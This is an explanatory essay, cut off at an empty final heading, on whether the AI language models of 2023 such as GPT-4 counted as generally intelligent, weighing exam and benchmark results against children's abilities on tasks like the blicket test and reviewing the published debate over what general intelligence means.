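# Were the AI systems of 2023 generally intelligent, given what young children could do that they could not?

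## What is being asked, and why compare a machine with a child?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a computer program that answered questions on almost any subject and passed a simulated version of the exam that American law graduates take before they may practise. Some researchers argued that year that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general intelligence, had arrived. Others, including psychologists who study children, replied that such programs still failed at puzzles a preschooler can solve. The two camps disagreed partly about what GPT-4 could do, but more about what general intelligence is and which tasks a mind or a machine must be able to do to count as having it.

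In the blicket test, a child works out what makes an unfamiliar machine go. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a version in her 2019 Smithsonian essay *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* that uses a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects rest on it. The child might see that two red blocks set it off but a green block and a yellow block do not. Gopnik reports that after one or two such demonstrations, even eighteen-month-olds grasp that the two objects have to match, and then choose two objects of the same shape. She wrote before GPT-4 existed, so her essay provides evidence about children but not about the models of 2023.

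### GPT-4 and its exam results

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network whose basic function is to predict text. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Repeated over an enormous body of writing, these small adjustments produce a model that can continue an essay or a computer program, and can therefore answer a question. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI then tuned the model with human feedback, a further round of training that favours the kinds of answer people prefer. Tuning made little difference to the exam results. The model did equally well on average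 on multiple-choice questions before and after tuning, so this ability came mostly from predicting text.

The finished model's parameters do not change when someone asks it a question, and OpenAI lists among GPT-4's limitations that it "does not learn from its experience". GPT-4 can, however, take up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. OpenAI tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with five solved questions in the prompt before each scored one, and GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly. Such examples affect the model's answers only while they are in the prompt. Whether this counts as learning matters a good deal to the dispute.

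GPT-4 had several rivals in 2023, including Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini, and Meta's Llama 2, but much of the argument has been about GPT-4. OpenAI published a long list of its exam scores next to human ones. A percentile here is the share of human test-takers whom the model outscored.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate admissions) | 169 of 170 | about 99th |
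| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 298 of 400 | about 90th |
| SAT Math (college admissions) | 700 of 800 | about 89th |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | about 54th |
| AP English Literature (high school) | 2 of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

The same model scored near the top on one test of English and near the bottom on another. Such an uneven profile, which many authors call jagged, would be odd in a person.

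The bar result is the most famous of these figures and also the least reliable. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traces the 90th-percentile figure to score charts from February sittings in Illinois, where most candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. Among people taking the exam for the first time, GPT-4's score of 298 was at about the 62nd percentile, and its essay score was at about the 42nd. Among those who passed, its overall score was between the 45th and 48th percentiles, and its essay score was at about the 15th. GPT-4 still passed comfortably, since the most common pass mark is 270, though the paper also questions how graders marked the essays.

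Another worry is that the training data may have contained the exam questions or similar ones. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the problems. It ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Outsiders could not repeat the check, because OpenAI did not disclose how it had put the training data together. Newer exams are less likely to have this problem. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the June 2023 paper of JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, which was too recent to have been in the training data. GPT-4 earned 49 of 229 marks on the questions without images. Even so, that score projects to somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentile of applicants, if the questions with images were no harder. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), GPT-4 got 24 of 40 points on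 a university algorithms exam, about the same as the average student, though the graders knew they were marking GPT-4's answers. These results suggest that memorised questions cannot account for all of GPT-4's success.

Memorisation may account for some of the unevenness in GPT-4's exam results. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, cite its scores on the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. GPT-4 got 93.8% in English, where the human average was 69%, but 43.5% in physics, where the human average was 71%. They call this cramming, meaning that the model does well where memorised material helps a lot and worse where it has to reason. The physics score fits that reading, though it would fit equally well if the model could reason to some extent but made mistakes in long calculations.

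### What "general intelligence" can mean

People often mean different things when they ask whether GPT-4 was generally intelligent. Some are asking about breadth, the range of tasks a system can do competently, whether or not it excels at any of them. The history of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) favours this sense. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers took up the term around 2000, out of frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but did nothing else. Compared with Deep Blue, a model that can attempt both a law exam and a biology exam is plainly general.

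Others take intelligence to mean the ability to learn new things. On this view, a system shows intelligence by handling a task that nothing has prepared it for. A long list of existing skills is weak evidence, because someone may have built in each one separately. Exams are also a poor test of this ability. Mitchell complains that the SAT and the bar exam cannot distinguish a machine that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly.

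A more demanding standard is human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter goes further and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets either standard depends on which humans it is compared with. If they are competent adults, a four-year-old does not have general intelligence, which few people would accept. Ma and colleagues add conditions that are not part of any of these senses, such as that an agent generate new tasks for itself and have values that guide which ones it chooses.

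Psychologists also have a statistical notion of general intelligence, the g factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the single quantity that statisticians extract from these correlations. The pattern starts early, and Suffill, Schonberg and colleagues (2022) mention it as one possible reason why children who know more words also tend to do better at inductive reasoning and at understanding false beliefs. But g describes how people differ, and nobody can compute it from the scores of a single person or machine. GPT-4's exam scores therefore cannot show that it has g. Psychologists also disagree about what g is. Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told Scientific American that IQ tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions, and Gopnik, in the same article, denied that general intelligence exists at all, in people or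 in machines.

### How the child became the yardstick

The comparison with children is nearly as old as the computer. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and considered how to build a machine that could play it. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might write the program by hand in fifty years. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested simulating a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and that the program would therefore be short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. It did not matter much to Turing if the machine lacked legs or eyes, because Helen Keller's education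 had shown, he thought, that two-way communication between teacher and pupil was enough.

Turing proposed building a machine that resembles a child's mind and then teaching it, as an easier way to produce an adult mind. In *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a late 2022 column for the Association for Psychological Science, Gopnik calls this proposal a different and harder test than Turing's famous one, because adults possess knowledge whereas children construct it from experience. Language models partly follow Turing's plan. They begin with little built in and learn the rest, and tuning by human feedback resembles the rewards and punishments that Turing thought could be at most a part of teaching. But unlike any child, they learn mostly from a vast amount of finished text.

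Roboticists have also compared machines with children. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The idea that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse, became known as Moravec's paradox. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), notes that language models of the time can solve mathematical olympiad problems but cannot write down the answer with a pencil.

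The paradox is less well supported as a law of nature. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, on the site AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has ever tested it and that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. If he is right, the paradox leaves out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Moravec was also writing about perception and movement, so his observation gives no reason to expect a language model to fail a blicket test described entirely in words.

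Before language models arrived, researchers had already given a machine a young child's IQ test. In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) tested ConceptNet 4 on the verbal part of the Wechsler scale for children aged four to seven. ConceptNet 4 was a store of common-sense facts contributed by web users. Each fact linked two concepts by a relation such as "is a" or "used for". The team wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to turn the test questions into queries. Marked as a four-year-old, ConceptNet had a verbal IQ of 100, the average for that age. Marked as a five-year-old it had 88, and as a seven-year-old 72.

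ConceptNet's average score combined very uneven results. On subtests where 10 is the norm for the age, it scored 13 for vocabulary and 13 for saying what two things have in common, but 7 for guessing a thing from clues and 7 for comprehension, the part closest to common sense. Depending on which three subtests the examiner counted, it ranked anywhere from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds. Its mistakes were also unlike a child's. When practice clues described a big yellowish-brown African cat whose males have manes, its top answer was "dog" and its next was "farm". Ohlsson and colleagues denied that the result showed ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. An IQ score is a fair summary of a child because children's abilities tend to rise and fall together. Where abilities do not, the score predicts little outside the test, and GPT-4's percentiles call for the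 same caution.

### The child as a low bar and as a high bar

One use of the child in the argument over the 2023 models is to show how little general intelligence requires. A four-year-old cannot draft a contract, and Gopnik herself calls young children "dramatically bad at planning and decision making", but most people would still say that the child is generally intelligent. If they are right, general intelligence does not require passing exams or matching adults on most tasks, and a defender of GPT-4 can fairly say that a list of its failures does not disqualify it. This does not settle how much passing an exam shows about a machine's intelligence.

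The child sets a high bar when she does things that the machine cannot. Gopnik's column describes a four-year-old who noticed the clock on Berkeley's bell tower and decided that someone had put it up there so that children could not reach it and break it. When asked why the clock is there, GPT-3, which predates the 2023 systems, replied that it was there to tell the time, or because it was "a campanile clock". The anecdote illustrates what the critics had in mind, which is the ability to come up with a new and plausible idea, unprompted, after seeing very little of the world. It is only one anecdote about an older model, so it proves nothing about GPT-4.

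How much such a gap matters depends on what one means by general intelligence. If it means breadth, failing the blicket test is one failure to weigh against a great many successes, but if it means the ability to learn new things, that failure matters more than almost anything else.

Anyone who uses the child in both ways at once needs to explain why the machine's failures count against general intelligence and the child's do not. The obvious explanation is that the child will outgrow them. A four-year-old who cannot read a contract today may be a lawyer in twenty-five years, and will get there by the same kind of learning that solves the blicket test, whereas GPT-4's parameters do not change after training. A defender of GPT-4's generality can answer that in-context learning already lets the model take on new tasks, and that learning slowly does not make a child's intelligence more general.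 Without relying on the word "general", Gopnik argues that children have one particular ability, learning about the world by exploring it, which language models lack because they are closer to libraries than to minds.

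## What is the case that such breadth already is general intelligence?

The best-known argument that AGI had already arrived is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published in the magazine Noema in October 2023. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google Research, and Norvig had been Google's director of research before he moved to Stanford. They argued that models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, and that people decades later would recognise them as its first true examples. They admitted that the models invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple arithmetic wrong, but they thought a system could be general and still make many mistakes.

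### How a general system differs from a narrow one

The argument starts from the limits of earlier programs. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, SYSTRAN only translated, and Deep Blue only played chess. Later neural networks such as AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs, and AlphaGo, which played Go, succeeded where hand-written rules had failed, but their designers still chose the task and prepared the training for it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call even a network that learns many tasks at once narrow, because engineers had to think of each task beforehand. For them, a general system is one that can take on tasks its makers never thought of.

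They held that the models of 2023 were general in five ways. The models covered any topic that people had written about online. They performed many kinds of task, from summarising and translating to making decisions and calling on other software. They handled several modalities, or kinds of input and output. The most popular models worked with text and images, and some systems also processed sound and video or controlled robots. They conversed in dozens of languages, and could translate between two languages even when the training data had no example translations for that pair. Finally, users could instruct them in new tasks. The evidence was better for some of these five than for others. Part of the claim about modalities, for instance, concerned what such models could handle "in principle".

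The argument depends mostly on instructability, which rests on in-context learning, because it lets a model do things its makers didn't plan. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define the made-up word "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate", and ask a model for some. They conclude that in-context learning extends a model's range beyond its training data to anything that can be described.

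Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also say that general intelligence is a scorecard with many dimensions, not a yes-or-no matter, and that better measurements show it to be continuous. This is hard to reconcile with their sharp break between narrow and general systems. (According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised another classification for offering only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels.) One way to reconcile the scorecard with the break is to say that the break concerns who sets the tasks, while how well a system does them is a matter of degree. But then crossing the break might not mean much, since a system could accept any task and do nearly all of them badly. The argument therefore also needs a claim about competence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that frontier models can perform "competently at pretty much any information task that can be done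 by ...", provided that people can pose and answer the task in ordinary language and measure performance on it.

### ENIAC and its flaws

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig respond to the models' mistakes by comparing the models with ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use by later standards. But it could follow sequences, loops and conditional instructions, so people could program it for many purposes, unlike predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer. Historians still count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that the models of 2023 are likewise already general, though later ones will improve on them. In their view, anyone who requires every flaw to be fixed first, including flaws that people share, is asking for superintelligence rather than general intelligence.

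This is a fair point about flaws in general, but nobody has a definition of general intelligence comparable to the one for general-purpose computers. A general-purpose computer can, given enough time and memory, carry out any computation that any other computer can. That follows from its design, and slowness or burnt-out parts do not change it. Without a similar definition of general intelligence, it is hard to say whether a given failing of GPT-4 resembles ENIAC's slowness or the Differential Analyzer's lack of loops. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubts that Turing would have extended the idea of universality from computation to intelligence at all. Easwaran finds it natural to read Turing as taking intelligence to be behaviour that suits a range of circumstances, and behaviour that comes too slowly may not suit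 them.

Some critics think they know what is missing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds that AGI will need machinery for manipulating symbols, and the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that differences from human language use leave these programs with "ineradicable defects". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that there are two kinds of criticism. In a prescriptive criticism, the critic demands that a system be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this because they think passing should be enough, and that if it is not, someone should improve the test. In an empirical criticism, the critic predicts that a certain design will not work, and is proved wrong if a system of that design passes a well-constructed test.

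The distinction does not answer a critic who only observes that a model fails. Someone who gave GPT-4 a blicket test and watched it fail would not be making a claim about how to build a mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig grant that people who devise such tests do useful work, but advise them to wait a few weeks before calling AI "hype", because newer and larger models keep passing the tests. This was a shrewd forecast, but a later model's success does not show that the models of 2023 could do the task.

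They are also sceptical about exam results. They note that when a person passes a law exam, we assume she can handle many related questions, but developers often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on the test. They add that fluent prose leads people to overestimate whoever or whatever produced it. These concessions are sensible, but they leave less evidence for the claim about competence.

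One can also accept the argument about breadth but drop the word "intelligence", as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend in *On the Measure of a Model*. They argue that intelligence has no stable definition, and that tests of it fail to predict how well a model will summarise, write code or answer questions. They would measure generality directly, as reliable performance across many tasks, and they deny that intelligence makes such performance possible. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, by contrast, want to keep both "general" and "intelligence", in what they call their everyday meanings.

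Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his working notes online, made a milder claim. He called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", on the grounds that it did almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. He conceded a good deal with those adjectives. GPT-4 was amnesiac in that it kept nothing from its examples once they left the prompt. The restriction to short tasks also leaves out most of what teenagers do at school, where they spend months getting better at things they could not do at first. Matuschak drew his conclusion from GPT-4's test results, so any flaws in those results also weaken his conclusion.

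### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered the Noema essay the following week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They accused the essay's writers of lowering the standard for AGI. The year before, Marcus had drawn up criteria for AGI, including reliability, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term. The models of 2023 could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers, generalise about family relationships or keep to the rules of chess, even though their training data presumably explained all of these. Marcus and Davis asked Legg whether he accepted the essay's argument, and took his diplomatic answer as agreement that it had lowered the standard.

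They also objected to the phrase "the most important parts". Nobody has yet built an AGI that everyone accepts, so nobody knows which parts matter most. Planning with a detailed model of the world might turn out to be essential, and language models were weak at it. This objection seems right, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can say that generality is one important part, but they cannot rank it against parts that nobody has invented.

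According to the reply, Marcus's nine-year-old could do five-digit multiplication better than an LLM. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had partly anticipated this by citing Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who pointed out that arithmetic seems to appear suddenly as models grow if a test contains only five-digit problems, whereas easier problems and partial credit reveal gradual improvement. A model that fails Marcus's test may therefore have partly learned to multiply. Skill at multiplication is also poor evidence of general intelligence, since a pocket calculator beats both the model and the child. The example is stronger evidence against the claim about instructability. A teacher can describe long multiplication in a paragraph, and a nine-year-old who understands it can apply it, slowly, to numbers of any length. If models could learn in context anything that can be described, they should have been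 able to do the same.

Marcus and Davis point out that inventions often turn out to have uses their inventors did not foresee. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and other people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. The World Wide Web began as a way of sharing scientific papers. Neither is an AGI, so unforeseen uses are not enough for intelligence, as ENIAC also shows. But Marcus and Davis don't mention that someone had to work out how to make a graphics chip mine cryptocurrency, whereas the user who asks for equiantonyms only has to say what they are.

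Their last argument is weaker. They say that if language models were AGI, people would use them for everything, yet specialists in robotics, planning and game playing mostly used other methods. But a system can be generally intelligent even if a specialist beats it in every field. People have general intelligence, for example, though nobody employs them to do what a chess program does better.

### Could the models do "pretty much any information task"?

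Marcus and Davis call this claim "obviously not so". They list language tasks that they say no existing system did competently: answering questions, writing factual prose, summarising, checking whether a claim is true, reading a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness. They give no scores, and cross-examination probably falls outside the claim, which covers only tasks with measurable performance. Published tests from around the same time give a better idea of how far the claim was true.

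Some evaluations support Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view. *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (2023) compared ChatGPT, shortly before GPT-4 came out, with the best specialised method on each of 25 language tasks. ChatGPT scored lower on every task, by 25.5% on average, or by 12.8% without the eight tasks about emotions, where the right answer is often a matter of opinion. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried it on 20 sets of problems without giving it examples first. It did well on many that favour reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and badly on sequence tagging, which involves labelling each word in a sentence, for instance as part of a person's name. These results are roughly what one would expect of a competent generalist. However, ChatGPT may have seen some of these public test sets in training,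 and *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT* (2024), a review of such evaluations, found that it had limited ability to generalise to newly collected data.

Simple ciphers test the idea that a model can do whatever a user can describe. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on the internet often use a shift of 13 and seldom use others, though the rule is equally simple for all of them. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on decoding such messages. On the rarer shifts, the models were less accurate and their wrong answers were further from the right one. GPT-4 sometimes produced a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do", instead of the actual message, and sometimes a sentence about codes, apparently because the instructions had mentioned decoding. A child who can count along the alphabet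 would find a shift of 12 no harder than a shift of 13, but GPT-4's accuracy evidently depended on how often people had written about the task and how likely the answer was as English text.

The most damaging scores come from *GAIA* (2023), a test for AI assistants that Mialon and colleagues published a month after the Noema essay. It has about 450 questions at three levels of difficulty. Each has a single unambiguous answer, so the questions meet all the conditions that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attached to their claim. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints one of the easiest, which is how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to run as far as the Moon at its closest if he could keep up his record marathon pace. To answer it, one has to look up the figures, divide and round. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists the following percentages of correct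 answers.

| Who or what answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Search engine alone | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Comparing people with GPT-4 alone is unfair, because many of the questions require looking things up and a person without the web would also do badly. Plugins, which connected GPT-4 to other services, make the comparison fairer. The GAIA team picked suitable plugins by hand for each question and described the resulting score as an estimate of what GPT-4 might do with better tools. With these plugins, it answered fewer than a third of the easiest questions and none of the hardest. The human scores may be slightly too high, since they come from the annotators who checked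 the questions, but that cannot explain a gap of more than seventy points.

The gap has since narrowed a good deal. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, correctly answered 64.8% of the 165 questions in GAIA's public set. The table's results come from different questions, so the two are only roughly comparable.

So it was false that the models of 2023 performed "competently at pretty much any information task." More accurately, they would attempt nearly any task put into words, and did a large and varied share of them competently. This was still a great change from Deep Blue. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that the models had breadth, but it had more gaps than they allowed.

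### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment for Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view, which Gopnik holds, that there is no such thing. They count children among those who have it: "Children, average adults and an acknowledged genius such as Einstein all have general intelligence" (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026, a page of extracts). Chen and colleagues say that people have it at different levels and with different strengths, and that machines should be allowed the same variation.

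So Chen and colleagues count children among the generally intelligent. They do not say how young the children may be, and they give no argument for including them, though few readers would want one. Their test is whether a system has "the core cognitive abilities" at levels comparable to those of people, so outdoing a child at something is not enough. Including children lowers the level that a machine must reach, but leaves open which abilities it must have. A model could beat every ten-year-old at law and chemistry and still lack a core ability that all ten-year-olds have.

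Chen and colleagues characterise general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means being able to work in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. They admit any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one. They do not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of working, and they do not think a system is ruled out by lacking a body, lacking goals of its own or needing far more data than a child.

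The central step is an inference from behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that we conclude other people are intelligent because that best explains what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand, and that we should treat machines the same way. The rival explanation is that models merely recombine patterns from their training data, which predicts that they will fail at truly new problems. Each time a model solves one, defenders of this explanation have to predict failure at something harder instead. Chen and colleagues call it dogmatic to hold on to hypotheses that "retreat before each new success".

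Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The lowest, the Turing-test tier, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The tiers cannot be requirements for general intelligence, because a four-year-old who cannot read would fail the lowest one.

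Several critics reject the inference. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, points out that an enormous look-up table could in principle give a good answer to every typed question without being intelligent. He says the inference works for people because we know that they produce their answers in much the way we do. We also know that a language model came about very differently, and he thinks we should draw on everything we know when making the inference. Behaviour alone does not guarantee intelligence, as he says, but a language model is not a look-up table. Maudlin also allows that we do not yet understand how people produce their answers, which makes it hard to say how different the two processes are.

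Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He argues that we already know how language models work. Their makers optimised them to predict tokens, which he says explains what they write without bringing in intelligence. But knowing that training rewarded good predictions does not explain how a model decodes one cipher and fails at another. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account" of how the abilities emerged. Vannacci would accept AGI only on evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. Oddly, people would fail that standard too if neuroscientists one day accounted for human behaviour completely.

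The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that no evidence of this kind could support the case. He compares language models to stage magicians. However good the trick, we know it is not real magic because we know what sort of method produced it. In Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's terms, this is a prescriptive criticism. Feser's view of intelligence centres on grasping abstract concepts and reasoning with them, and anyone who does not already share it has little reason to accept the comparison. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes the more practical objection that engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so it is circular to use that appearance as evidence that the models think.

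### From 2026 back to 2023

Chen and colleagues write about "current LLMs", and much of their evidence did not exist in 2023. Johnson cites a Turing-test result from March 2025, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The olympiad medals also went to later models. GPT-4 could read and hold a conversation, so it met most of the requirements of the lowest tier. Its marks on the JEE Advanced paper show that it fell well short of the expert tier in places.

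Someone who accepts the comment might still apply its conclusion to earlier systems. If children count as generally intelligent, and a conversation is enough evidence that a person is, then GPT-4 arguably qualified when it was released. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini seems to think so. Replying to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), he wrote that the answer had been yes "for more than two years", but he gave no reasons.

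But, as with ConceptNet's IQ, success at one task predicts less about a machine than about a person. Someone who can discuss contract law can almost certainly look up two numbers and divide them, but GPT-4's GAIA scores suggest that it was unsafe to assume the same of GPT-4. Judging the model therefore required more evidence than judging a person, yet in 2023 there was less evidence about the model, and it was more mixed. The later successes count against Chomsky's prediction of ineradicable defects, since they show that developers could remove at least some of them, but they do not show that GPT-4 already had its successors' abilities.

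### Benchmarks and flexibility

Marcus returned to the argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026), a reply to the Nature comment. The three researchers argue that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are not evidence of flexibility in the real world. In a summary reprinted in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro also accuses people who announce AGI of changing its definition and ignoring that quite different processes can produce the same output.

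The objection to benchmarks is that good test results may not show breadth and depth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes the surrounding circumstances, so a high score may reflect pattern recognition. Developers also have a financial motive to train models on the tests or on close imitations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing from the question, but became unstable after small changes to it. These results support their concern, because a doctor who did not need the patient's X-ray to get the right answer would probably be relying on something other than medicine. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses similar doubts about benchmarks to defend the much stronger thesis that AGI is mathematically impossible, but one can accept the doubts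 without accepting that thesis.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the same output can come from different processes, and they describe an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final verdicts of people and models often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is better evidence than a look-up table that nobody could build, because it comes from actual models and shows that they behave differently from people. It also shows that researchers can detect different processes from behaviour if they look at more than the final answer, which supports the method Chen and colleagues defend.

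Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They note that few firms report meaningful returns from AI, and that one economist expects it to raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But people can be generally intelligent without being useful to a firm, and children are the clearest example.

The history of the definition partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. In 2007, Legg and Hutter described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, which requires more than answering questions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues summarise the original standards as robustness, reliable generalisation to new situations and the pursuit of goals without prompting, but they do not say how children fare by them. A four-year-old certainly pursues her own goals and copes with new situations every day, but she is not reliable at much. The premise that children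 have general intelligence is false if it requires reliability at an adult's level. If it requires only flexibility, children have it, and scores on familiar kinds of exam are poor evidence of whether GPT-4 did.

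## How can a model be given a child's test fairly?

A four-year-old cannot sit an exam, so psychologists have developed other ways to find out what young children understand. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank argued in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) that the same methods can help researchers understand language models. But psychologists designed these methods for children, and a test that is fair to a child can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

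### What psychologists do with children

A child who picks the right object may have worked out the answer or remembered it. To rule out memory, experimenters build machines that she cannot have seen before and make up words for them. *Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023) says the word "blicket" was invented for this reason. No child would have heard it, so knowing a lot of English would not help.

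Experimenters also ask control questions. In the best-known false-belief task, Sally hides a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box without Sally knowing. The child has to say where Sally will look. "In the basket" is correct, but a child who missed the move would say the same. So the experimenter also asks where the marble really is, and the answer about Sally counts only if the child gets this right.

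Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers watch where they look and for how long. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, mention a study in which infants of six to nine months, who could not yet talk, looked towards objects that someone named. Infants also tend to look longer at things they did not expect. In 1992 Karen Wynn reported that five-month-olds who had watched dolls go behind a screen looked longer when it dropped to reveal the wrong number of dolls, which suggests that they had kept track.

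Psychologists can spend years disputing what a child's test result means. Melanie Mitchell describes one case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2007, researchers showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group pointed out that the circle had bounced when it reached the top. When they varied which scene included the bounce, infants tended to choose the character from that scene, and when the circle bounced in both, they chose each character about half the time. The original team replied with new experiments, but in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant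 preference for the helper. When a model is compared with children, the children's results may therefore need as much checking as the model's.

### What a paragraph of text leaves out

A language model cannot watch a puppet show, so when Kosoy and colleagues tested LaMDA, a Google model older than GPT-4, they described the puppet shows in words and turned the looking-time measures into questions. This changes what the test requires. An infant watching the hill has to see that one moving shape is helping another. A written version that states who helps whom removes that step, and it also leaves out the bounce that a sceptic would want to vary. The model mostly has to answer whether helpers are nicer than hinderers, which people have written a great deal about.

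The written version can also be harder than the original. An infant can show surprise without understanding any question, but LaMDA had to interpret one to say whether a car still existed after it drove behind a curtain. A child can often handle the materials, too. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* describes a puzzle about moving gumballs from one bowl to another, which researchers gave to GPT-3 as a story. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate methods that made no mechanical sense. Taylor Webb, one of the researchers, said that children can easily solve such puzzles. But a child with the bowls in front of her can try something, watch the gumballs spill and try again. GPT-3 may have failed because it lacked practical knowledge, or because it couldn't experiment with the bowls.

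### Errors that flatter a model

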